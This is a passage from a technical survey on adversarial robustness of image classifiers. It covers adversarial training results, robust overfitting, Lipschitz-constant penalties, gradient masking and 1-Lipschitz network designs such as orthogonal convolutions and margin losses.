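| About 3,000 neurons | FGSM | 97.8% | 0.223 |
| About 3,000 neurons | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 |

The mean radius grew by a factor of three to nine. (Another table in the same paper gives 0.027 and 0.068 for the ordinary networks, which makes the growth slightly larger.)

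The means exclude misclassified images, which favours PGD in the larger network. The PGD version classified only 77 of the 100 images correctly, while the FGSM version classified all 100 correctly. If each misclassified image counts as a radius of zero, both versions average 0.223. In both PGD-trained networks, the least robust test image had a critical radius of only 0.007, far below both the mean and the training radius of 0.3.

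Results for convolutional digit classifiers were mixed. PGD training at 0.3 raised one network's mean radius from 0.127 to 0.288 and its accuracy from 98.6% to 98.8%. Training the same architecture at 0.1 raised the mean radius only to 0.133. The true gain may be larger, because the verifier often ran out of time or memory. On average, this left a gap of 0.053 between the largest radius it proved safe and the smallest at which it found an adversarial example.

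Enlarging the radius reduces accuracy much more on traffic signs. PGD training raised a fully connected network's mean radius from 0.008 to 0.027 but lowered its accuracy from 80.0% to 61.3%.

The method largely failed on CIFAR-10, where the verifier returned no answer at any radius for about half or more of the test images on the PGD-trained networks. The evidence for CIFAR-10 comes from attacks instead. For one convolutional network, PGD training raised accuracy under a PGD attack of radius 8/255 from 0.4% to 35.7% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 65.0% to 59.3%.

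### No bound away from the data, and no proof

Adversarial training only acts near the training inputs, but its benefit can carry over to new images of the same kind. On the digit and traffic-sign networks, Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the critical radii of training and test images. Roth and colleagues measured how far an input can move before many ReLUs switch. They found that adversarial training increased this distance around test images, but had no effect around inputs drawn at random from the whole input space.

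Salvatore and colleagues studied the same limitation. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in roughly 20 by the higher of their two estimates. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional classes, but even the most robust confidently labelled vast numbers of images that no person would recognise.

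Adversarial training also does not necessarily favour a small global Lipschitz constant. In the earlier example with training points at 0 and 1, training with r = 0.4 would favour the steep score (L = 10) over the straight one (L = 2). At the point 0, whose label is −1, the steep score stays at −1 throughout the ball, while the straight score rises to −0.2. Any reduction is in the local constants near the data, which Yang and colleagues measured in work covered later.

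Adversarial training also gives no proof of robustness, even at the training points. As Brau and colleagues point out, an attack only approximates the inner maximum, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The steep score shows how an attack can fail. Around the point 0 with r = 0.45, the score is flat up to 0.4 and then rises by 0.5. The gradient at 0 is zero, so FGSM doesn't move. PGD finds the rise only if its random start lands beyond 0.4, which happens one time in 18 when starts are drawn uniformly from −0.45 to 0.45.

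Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and it depends on how strong the attack is. Most researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses. *MeanSparse* (2024) lists the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues at 76.36% on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 73.71%, so at least 265 of the 10,000 test images had adversarial examples that 50 steps of PGD missed.

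### Robust overfitting

Training for too long can undo part of the gain, an effect called *robust overfitting*. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines as training continues.

Robust accuracy requires a prediction that is correct on the original image and stable within r. To explain the decline in robust accuracy, Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and tracked the shares of correct and stable predictions separately. They attribute robust overfitting mainly to falling stability rather than to errors on unaltered images. Falling stability means that the distance to a class change drops below r for more and more test images.

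An untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, so it must lose some stability to learn to tell classes apart. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack on images held out from training peaks and then falls as training continues. The usual remedy is to keep the weights from the peak.

Wider networks were more accurate on unaltered images but less stable, and their local Lipschitz constants were generally larger. In one comparison, a network five times the basic width slightly outperformed one ten times the basic width under attack. Wu and colleagues recommend a larger λ for wider networks, because a value tuned on a small network is too weak for a large one. Their theoretical explanation is less secure than their measurements, because they show that an upper bound on the local constant grows with the square root of the width, which doesn't prove that the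 constant itself grows.

### Results on CIFAR-10

More training data has helped a lot, and much of it is now synthetic. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES to train networks on a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 million distinct generated images, at a ratio of one to seven. Their largest network processed 500 million training samples and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with the previous record of 71.07%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%. Another network, trained without any real photographs, reached 71.7% under attack.

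*MeanSparse* modifies a network after training by suppressing small deviations of its internal features from their averages. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network under AutoAttack to 75.28%, the highest CIFAR-10 entry at that radius in the July 2026 analysis of RobustBench in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The training recipe has changed little. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still calls TRADES with generated images the state of the art. It reports consistent improvements from also using the internal features of a diffusion model, the type of model that generated the images.

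Robust networks remain less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared them with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture and found them 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The leading *MeanSparse* network, at 93.6%, is 5.9 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of any architecture.

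Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to results from many network and dataset sizes, and the curves level off near 90% accuracy under attack. They estimate that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, even with unlimited good training data.

The ceiling may partly reflect the choice of radius. Three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. If people would also recognise every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced something that looked like another class, so a radius of 8/255 is too large for those images. Without them, the network's accuracy under attack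 rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

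## Training penalties that lower the Lipschitz constant

Adversarial training reduces a network's sensitivity by attacking every training image, which is slow. A penalty targets the sensitivity directly. Training then minimises

average loss + λ · R(f),

where R(f) is a number meant to grow with the network's sensitivity, and λ sets how much fit to give up in exchange for a smaller R. Researchers have computed R from gradients at the training images, from the weights, from a bound on the whole network and from outputs at pairs of nearby inputs. Some of these control an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Others can be close to zero for a network with very steep slopes.

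### Why a small constant limits the worst loss

The theoretical case for penalising L concerns data that differ from the training set. The Wasserstein distance between two collections of labelled inputs is the smallest average distance that the inputs must move, keeping their labels, to turn one collection into the other. Let L_ℓ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input. An input that moves by a distance d can raise its own loss by at most L_ℓ · d, and averaging over all the inputs gives

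worst average loss within Wasserstein distance r ≤ average loss + r · L_ℓ.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores has Euclidean norm at most √2, so L_ℓ is at most √2 · L, and lowering L lowers this bound.

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, proved that the two sides are equal when the loss is a convex function of the input and inputs can lie anywhere in the space, under mild technical conditions. Here is an example with the score s(x) = x, the label +1 and every training input at x = 3. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˣ), or about 0.05 at x = 3, and L_ℓ = 1. For r = 1:

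- moving every input down by 1 raises the average loss by 0.08;
- moving 1% of the inputs down by 100 raises it by 0.97;
- moving 0.1% of them down by 1,000 raises it by 0.997.

The increase approaches r · L_ℓ = 1 only when a tiny share of the data moves very far. An adversarial attack moves each image by at most r, and pixel values can't change by 100. The bound still holds for such attacks, but it can greatly overstate their effect.

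A deep network's loss is also not convex in its input. Cranko and colleagues limit the resulting gap between the bound and the true worst case using the loss's convex envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds the loss. If the envelope is flat, their limit on the gap equals r · L_ℓ, so the theorem no longer shows that the bound is close to the true worst case. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) extends the equality to some losses with no global Lipschitz constant by using a weaker condition that depends on the training data.

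*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the straight line r · L_ℓ with a curve. For each distance t, it finds the largest rise in loss that moving any training input by up to t can cause, much as the modulus of continuity does for outputs. The lowest concave curve on or above those values bounds the rise in average loss. If L_ℓ is 10 but the loss can never rise by more than 2, the Lipschitz bound at r = 1 is 10, while the curve stays at or below 2.

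For small r, the previous section's first-order estimate of the worst loss still applies. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2023) derives it for the case where every input may move by up to r. If r instead limits the root-mean-square movement, the estimate uses the root-mean-square gradient in place of the average gradient. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) adds this root-mean-square term to a loss for training language models. The true worst loss can be higher than either estimate.

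### Gradients at the training images

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, penalise both the average gradient and the largest one:

average of ℓ + ε · average of ‖∇ₓℓ‖_* + λ · maximum of ‖∇ₓℓ‖_*.

Here ‖·‖_* is again the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The method uses one-step adversarial training with radius ε, which is equivalent to first order to penalizing the average term. For the maximum term, it uses the largest gradient in each small batch of training images. Each update needs one attack gradient, compared with seven in the standard PGD training of the time.

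To minimise a gradient's size exactly, the training program has to differentiate the gradient itself, which takes a second backward pass. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, avoid this by estimating the size from two values of the loss:

‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖_* ≈ [ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)] / h,

where d is the attack direction and h = 0.001.

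Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi tested versions of a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean PGD attack. Without the attack, every version misclassified about 4% of the test images.

| Training | Median distance to an error | Errors at radius 0.1 | Largest loss gradient on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 54.0% | 85.2 |
| One-step attack, maximum norm | 0.18 | 24.6% | 35.8 |
| One-step attack, Euclidean norm | 0.30 | 13.5% | 32.1 |
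| Euclidean attack, maximum-gradient penalty and tanh layer | 0.56 | 12.1% | 9.2 |

The median distance in the last row is nearly double that in the row above, but the last row's network also has an extra layer that passes the scores through tanh, so the table doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. On CIFAR-100, the same combination of penalty and tanh layer lowered the error rate at radius 0.1 from 53.8% to 42.6%. These results date from 2018, before AutoAttack. The leading networks on CIFAR-10 now rely on adversarial training with generated images.

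The *cross-Lipschitz penalty*, which Hein and Andriushchenko proposed in 2017 alongside their certificate, acts on the scores instead of the loss. For n training images and K classes it is

R(f) = (1 / nK²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ ‖∇fⱼ(xᵢ) − ∇fₖ(xᵢ)‖₂².

Each term of the penalty measures how fast the gap between two scores changes at a training image, and the certificate requires this rate to be small. A change to the image that raises every score equally can't alter the prediction, so it doesn't count toward the penalty. For example, if the scores for cat and dog both have the gradient (5, 0), the penalty is zero, whereas a penalty on the whole Jacobian would be large. Computing the penalty takes one gradient per class for each image, so the amount of computation grows with the number of classes.

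Neither penalty gives a guarantee, because both measure gradients only at the training images. Finlay, Calder and colleagues warn that the largest gradient at those images can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant.

### Penalties and limits on the weights

Controlling the weights limits the slope everywhere, including far from the data. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) add a multiple of the squared spectral norms of the layers:

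R(f) = ½ · (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + … + ‖W_N‖²).

At each update, one or two steps of power iteration per layer estimate the spectral norms. The penalty shrinks only the direction that a layer stretches most, while ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, shrinks every direction. The spectral penalty doesn't set a limit in advance, but the product of the final norms is an upper bound on L if the method used to compute them can't underestimate them.

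Gouk and colleagues (2018) set a limit c for each layer and enforce it after every training update:

W ← W / max(1, ‖W‖/c).

The formula leaves the matrix unchanged if its norm is already below c. Otherwise, it divides every entry by the same number. Clipping the singular values instead lowers only those above c.

If a layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5, and c = 1, rescaling divides both factors by 3, leaving 1 and about 0.17. Clipping lowers only the first factor, leaving 1 and 0.5. Both results have a spectral norm of 1, but rescaling also cuts the layer's sensitivity to its second input to a third, even though that input's factor was already below the limit.

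This matters because a certified radius depends on the margin divided by L. If two classes differ only in the second input, the original layer multiplies that difference by 0.5 and has a Lipschitz constant of 3, a ratio of 0.17. After rescaling, the layer multiplies the difference by 0.17 and has a constant of 1, so the ratio is the same. Clipping raises the ratio to 0.5. In a ReLU network without biases, rescaling a layer divides every score by the same number, so it changes neither the predictions nor the certified radii. Any benefit from rescaling has to come from later updates, when training rebuilds the margins within the limit.

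The loss of signal also builds up with depth. Over ten such layers, clipping preserves about 0.001 of a difference in the second input, while rescaling preserves less than 0.00000002. Clipping changes the matrix as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes to its entries, but it needs a full singular value decomposition. Rescaling needs only the largest singular value.

Parseval networks, which Cissé and colleagues introduced in 2017, go further by pushing every singular value towards 1. They penalise the squared entries of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix. A gradient step on this penalty changes a singular value s to

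s + β · s · (1 − s²),

where β is the step size. With β = 0.01, the example's factors move from 3 to 2.76 and from 0.5 to 0.504, and with enough steps both approach 1. The layer then preserves distances and no signal fades. Each step takes only a few matrix multiplications, but the singular values end up near 1, not exactly at it. Some networks use layers that meet the condition exactly, which the next section covers.

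Normalisation layers can undo all of these limits. *Batch normalisation* rescales each channel, so if it multiplies a channel by 4 after a layer of norm 1, the two together can have a Lipschitz constant of 4. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi examined four methods based on layer norms, including Gouk's and Cissé's, and found that only Gouk's implementation accounted for this rescaling.

*Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (2018) credits these methods with faster training, better robustness and better generalisation. Later comparisons were less favourable. Roth and colleagues found that a layer-by-layer norm penalty barely improved accuracy under attack. Cranko and colleagues compared Parseval networks with kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to stored examples. They trained the kernel classifiers under a limit on the Lipschitz constant. With Gaussian kernels,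 these classifiers were more accurate than Parseval networks under 100-step PGD attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, however, the attack altered 512 features that a separate network had extracted from each image, so that result doesn't measure robustness to pixel changes.

### When the bound is too loose

A norm penalty can reduce accuracy by restricting a network that was not very sensitive in the first place. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi computed products of layer norms between 10¹² and 10²³ for their networks, while the largest slopes they sampled were below 10. In a 34-layer network, a product of 10¹² corresponds to an average layer norm of about 2.25. Reducing the product to 10 would require cutting that average to 1.07, even if the true constant was already close to 10.

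The two-layer network for |x| is a small example of the same problem. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of its layer norms is 2. If each layer's norm must be at most 1, the network can compute only |x|/2, which has half the permitted Lipschitz constant.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, penalise the much tighter bound from LipSDP instead. They minimise

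loss(W) + μ · L²,

where L has to satisfy LipSDP's matrix condition for the weights W. With the multipliers fixed, a solver can handle that condition efficiently, so they keep a second copy of the weights, V, and alternate between the two:

1. Update W by ordinary training, with an extra term that pulls it towards V.
2. Solve a semidefinite program for the V that best balances a small L against staying close to W.
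3. Strengthen or weaken the pull according to how far apart W and V still are.

They compared this method with weight decay on MNIST, using a network with 50 hidden neurons:

| Training | Accuracy | Upper bound on L | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 seconds |
| Weight decay | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 seconds |
| Semidefinite penalty | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 seconds |

Both penalties reduced the bound about tenfold, but weight decay lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points and the semidefinite penalty by only 0.2. Training with the semidefinite penalty took 45 times as long as ordinary training, and the solver's computation grows with roughly the cube of the number of variables. Pauli and colleagues tested robustness only by adding random noise, so the experiment shows that a tighter penalty preserves accuracy but provides little evidence about robustness to attacks.

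A second version of the method fixes L in advance, so the limit holds for the copy V at every step of training, but not necessarily for W. Someone who needs the guarantee should therefore deploy V or compute a new bound for W. Since 2020, most research on guaranteed limits has turned to stacking 1-Lipschitz layers, which Brau and colleagues describe as by far the most common design.

### Pairs of nearby inputs

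Comparing outputs at two nearby inputs is cheaper than solving a semidefinite program. Usama and Chang (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*, add Gaussian noise to each training image x to get a second image x̄, then penalise the slope between them when it exceeds a target T:

β · max(0, ‖f(x̄) − f(x)‖ / ‖x̄ − x‖ − T).

This takes one extra pass through the network per image. With a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, one version of the penalty raised accuracy on noisy test images (standard deviation 0.3) from 38.3% to 63.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.8% to 88.9%. Training with stronger noise gave 72.4% on the noisy images and 84.6% on clean ones.

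These tests used random noise but no attacks. Usama and Chang also prove that a network meeting their condition keeps its label within a stated distance, but the proof treats f as both Lipschitz and limited to a finite set of labels. Only a constant function can be both over the whole input space.

The difference between two random inputs rarely points in the steepest direction. For a linear score with n inputs, the root-mean-square slope in a random direction is the steepest slope divided by √n. On a CIFAR-10 image √n is 55.4, so a typical slope of 0.1 between random inputs is compatible with a slope of about 5.5 in the direction an attacker would choose.

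Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) used a similar penalty in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. Their classifier stores one example image per class, called a prototype. A network φ turns each image into a short list of numbers, its embedding, and the classifier chooses the class whose prototype has the nearest embedding. If the nearest prototype is at distance 1.0 and the second nearest is at 1.6, the image's embedding can move by less than half the difference, 0.3, without changing the class. If φ also has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.5 around the image, any change to the image smaller than 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 leaves the class the same.

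To keep φ's constant small, they penalise

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²),

where y is a noisy copy of x and L is now the target, which they set to 0.032. On MNIST the combined model kept about 53% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with a maximum-norm radius of 0.20, where all the models without the penalty fell to nearly zero. A second attack supports this result. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the average Euclidean change it needed rose from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype classifier.

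The benefit was much weaker on colour images. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.194 with or without the penalty. With an ordinary linear last layer, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 79.0% to 76.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.2% to 65.2% on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The paper is inconsistent about whether the penalty helped this classifier under attack on CIFAR-10.

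The trained networks also often missed the target. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled MNIST pairs and 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs exceeded it. Raising the penalty's weight tenfold reduced the CIFAR-10 share to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the networks' robustness as empirical, not certified. Even if every pair met the target, that would not certify robustness, because shrinking all of φ's embeddings can meet any target without changing any prediction or the guaranteed radius.

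### Gradient masking

A network can have small gradients at its training points and still change its prediction after a small change in input. With training points again at 0 and 1, labelled −1 and +1, the score could stay at −1 up to x = 0.05, rise linearly to +1 by x = 0.06 and stay there. This score fits both labels, and its slope is zero at both training points, so a gradient penalty at those points is also zero. But its Lipschitz constant is 200, and the predicted class changes just 0.055 away from the training point at 0.

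As with the steep score earlier, FGSM stays at 0, while random guesses between 0 and 0.1 find the other class 45% of the time. This is *gradient masking*, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads an attack to them. Gradient penalties are especially prone to causing it because they encourage the flatness that stops the attack.

Masking can also arise from the loss. Suppose the correct class leads by a score of 2, and this lead changes with slope 1. The loss gradient is then 0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change any prediction or move any class boundary, but it shrinks the gradient to about 0.00000002, because the network now gives the correct class a probability of almost 1. Training can therefore reduce a penalty on the loss gradient by scaling up the scores on correctly classified images, without making the network more robust. The same scaling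 would multiply the cross-Lipschitz penalty by 100.

Defensive distillation, an earlier defence that retrains a network on another network's probabilities, failed for this reason. According to Khan and colleagues, its developers reported that it cut attack success to 0.5%, but in 2017 Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. The attack used the gap between class scores, which still has a usable slope when the loss is flat.

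Several results should make a tester suspect masking:

- a one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- accuracy stays high even when the attack has an unlimited radius;
- an attack that uses only the predicted labels does better than one that uses gradients.

Cranko and colleagues ran most of these checks on their kernel classifiers. Larger attack radii caused more errors, and very large radii made nearly every prediction wrong. PGD was more effective with ten steps than with one, and random search was less effective than PGD. These results count against masking, though they don't rule it out. The researchers also observed that the classifiers' gradients gave little information about how to change the class. They offered this as an explanation for the robustness, but the gradients of a masked network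 would also give little information.

Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi tried seven attacks, including one that used only predicted labels, and PGD was the strongest on every network. Their tanh layer flattens for large scores, which could mask gradients, and this result is some evidence that it didn't. But they ran the label-only attack on only 1,000 images, with 5,000 steps for each.

Measured robustness also depends on which loss the attack maximises. In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues mistakenly let the attack maximise the classification loss plus the Lipschitz penalty. The penalty weakened the attack, which made the network look much more robust than it was. Their final experiments attacked only the classification loss, but they ran PGD from a single random starting point per image and didn't use AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they retested 49 published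 defences. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

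## Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant

A penalty lowers a network's sensitivity, but the result must still be measured. Building the network entirely from layers whose Lipschitz constants can't exceed 1 avoids this step, because the whole network then has a constant of at most 1 throughout training. A prediction with margin m therefore has a certified radius of m/√2. The hard part is training such a network to produce large margins. Distances are Euclidean unless otherwise stated.

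### Why orthogonal layers suit the product bound

Dividing every layer of a trained network by its spectral norm would make the network 1-Lipschitz. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, explain that this works badly because it shrinks the range of the outputs by the product of all the norms. Limiting the norms during training works better, but a layer with a spectral norm of 1 may still shrink its inputs in directions other than the one it stretches most.

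Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 1. Each layer has a norm of 1, but together they halve every input. Twenty such alternating layers shrink every change in the input by a factor of 1,024, but the product of their norms, used as the Lipschitz bound, is still 1. The radii certified with this bound are about a thousandth of those the true constant would give.

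Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I. Its singular values are then all 1, and it rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound for a chain of them equals the true constant. Gradients also keep their length as they pass back through the layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must discard some directions but can preserve lengths in the others.

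### Sorting instead of ReLU

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative entries to zero, so small changes to them don't affect the output. Most 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use *MaxMin*, which takes the entries in pairs and puts the larger one first, so that (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). Sorting only reorders the numbers, so a small change to the input keeps its length.

The earlier network for |x| shows the benefit. With ReLUs and layer norms of at most 1, it could compute only |x|/2. With MaxMin it works as follows:

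1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), which has length |x|.
2. MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The last layer multiplies the entries by 1/√2 and −1/√2 and adds them, which gives |x|.

Both layers have a norm of 1, so the product bound equals the true constant. Brau and colleagues credit Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) with the general version, GroupSort, which sorts larger groups of entries.

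### Rescaling the columns of a matrix

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layer (AOL) lets training choose any matrix P, then rescales its columns:

1. Compute M = PᵀP, whose entries are the dot products between the columns of P.
2. For each column i, add up the absolute values in row i of M to get sᵢ.
3. Divide column i by √sᵢ, or set it to zero if sᵢ is zero.

The resulting matrix W has a spectral norm of at most 1. To prove this, take any vector v of length 1 and let wᵢ = vᵢ/√sᵢ. Since 2ab ≤ a² + b²,

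‖Wv‖² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ|(wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ sᵢwᵢ² = Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1.

The previous section's layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5. The method divides the layer's columns by those numbers and returns the identity matrix. It works less well when the columns are not orthogonal. If P has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), the rescaled matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41, so it shrinks one direction by more than half.

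The method doesn't require the columns to be orthogonal, but training tends towards nearly orthogonal matrices because overlapping columns produce a smaller range of outputs, which makes the loss harder to reduce. Once training ends, the scale factors can be merged into the weights, so predictions take no extra time.

### Convolutions and the Cayley transform

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the layer orthogonal, because neighbouring positions of the kernel overlap. For example, a one-dimensional kernel with weights 0.6 and 0.8 has length 1, but the layer multiplies a constant signal by 1.4 and shrinks a signal that alternates between 1 and −1 to a fifth of its size.

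AOL handles convolutions by computing one scale factor for each input channel from the kernel alone, so the work doesn't grow with the size of the image. Exact orthogonality takes more effort. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. A convolution that wraps around the image's edges acts on each wave frequency separately. With c channels, it multiplies the c numbers at each frequency by a c × c matrix B. The convolution is orthogonal if all these matrices are, in the sense that applies to complex numbers. The layer therefore does the following:

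1. Apply the Fourier transform to the kernel and the input.
2. At each frequency, compute A = B − B*, where B* is B transposed with its complex numbers conjugated.
3. Compute Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, the *Cayley transform* of A.
4. Multiply the input at that frequency by Q, then reverse the Fourier transform.

For example, if B has the rows (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), then A has the rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. The eigenvalues of A are imaginary, so I + A has no eigenvalue of zero and the inverse in step 3 always exists.

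The inversions take a lot of computation. A layer with 64 channels and a 32 × 32 image has to invert 1,024 matrices, each 64 × 64, and the work grows with the cube of the number of channels. The method also can't directly handle layers that skip positions to shrink the image.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, reduce this cost with a different formula at each frequency. For real numbers it is

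W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has fewer columns than rows. W reverses the directions that the columns of V span and leaves the perpendicular ones alone, so it preserves every length. The inverse involves only a matrix as wide as V. For the single column V = (2, 1), W has the rows (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). One such layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but a stack of them is more flexible.

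The formula is also exact apart from rounding. Two other methods only approximate an orthogonal layer, SOC with a truncated series and LOT with an iterative algorithm. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's layers could stop being orthogonal during training even in 64-bit arithmetic, in which case a certificate that assumes L = 1 might be wrong.

*Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of orthogonal and other 1-Lipschitz layers, reports that its orthogonal convolutions slow ImageNet-scale training by only about 10% compared with ordinary ones.

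### Residual layers that subtract

Many deep networks use residual layers, which add a block's output to its input. If the block is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can still double a change. The convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022, subtracts a carefully scaled block instead:

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with τ = 2/‖W‖².

The proof that this layer is 1-Lipschitz uses the same fact about ReLUs as LipSDP. Let x change by d, so that the ReLUs' inputs change by a = Wd and their outputs by c. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change, so cᵢ(aᵢ − cᵢ) ≥ 0 for each entry, and therefore a·c ≥ ‖c‖². The layer's output changes by d − τWᵀc, and

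‖d − τWᵀc‖² = ‖d‖² − 2τ(a·c) + τ²‖Wᵀc‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − τ(2 − τ‖W‖²)‖c‖².

The bracket is zero when τ = 2/‖W‖² and positive for smaller τ, so the output never changes by more than the input. With a single input, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, so this design can represent the absolute value without shrinking it or using a sorting activation.

An underestimate of ‖W‖ would make τ too large and invalidate the guarantee. SLL, a 2023 successor, avoids computing ‖W‖ by giving each neuron its own step size, computed from AOL's row sums.

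### Training directly on orthogonal matrices

The constructions so far train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into a safe one at every update. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with an orthogonal matrix W and change it only in ways that keep it orthogonal. Without the momentum terms that their optimiser adds, an update with step size η has three steps:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W.
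2. Keep only the part that rotates W, which is S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2.
3. Replace W with W·exp(−ηS).

S changes sign when transposed, and the exponential of any real matrix with this property is orthogonal. The new W is therefore orthogonal too.

Matrix exponentials are slow to compute, but the updates in large networks are small. When the Frobenius norm of the update matrix A is below 0.05, LipNeXt replaces exp(A) with I + A + A²/2. This approximation stretches a vector by at most two parts in ten million per update. To stop these errors from accumulating, the program resets every singular value to 1 after each pass through the training data.

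LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the image and flip its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel in each direction, and reverses the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the channels. If it does this to half the channels, the activation is equivalent to MaxMin up to a rotation before and after it.

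This design is simple enough to train in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory and time by keeping only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues caution that the Lipschitz constant is then valid only if the whole pipeline's arithmetic is accurate enough.

### Losses that ask for a margin

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a correct prediction at radius r if the margin M exceeds √2·r. At r = 36/255, the threshold is 0.20. The *hinge loss* targets it directly:

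max(0, √2·r − M).

This loss is zero for any image that already meets the threshold, so training makes no effort to widen its margin further. Prach and Lampert's *offset cross-entropy* has no such cut-off. It subtracts an offset m from the true class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting cross-entropy by t. With two classes, this gives

t · ln(1 + e^(−(M − m)/t)).

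The offset makes a margin of m count as a tie. The temperature controls how long training keeps raising the margins of images already past m. Suppose m = 0.2 and an image has a margin of 1. Raising the margin by a small amount reduces the loss by 17% of that amount at t = 0.5, but by almost nothing at t = 0.05. Training therefore favours large radii at high temperatures and accuracy at low ones.

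Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, point out that dividing the scores by t has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of 1/t. Two networks that are both "1-Lipschitz" can therefore differ greatly in how they balance accuracy and robustness. LiST chooses the Lipschitz constant L so that the network is *calibrated*, meaning that predictions made with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature T that best calibrates the network on held-out images, then replaces L with L/T. If the network is overconfident, T is above 1 and L decreases. Runs from four starting values of L converged to the same value.

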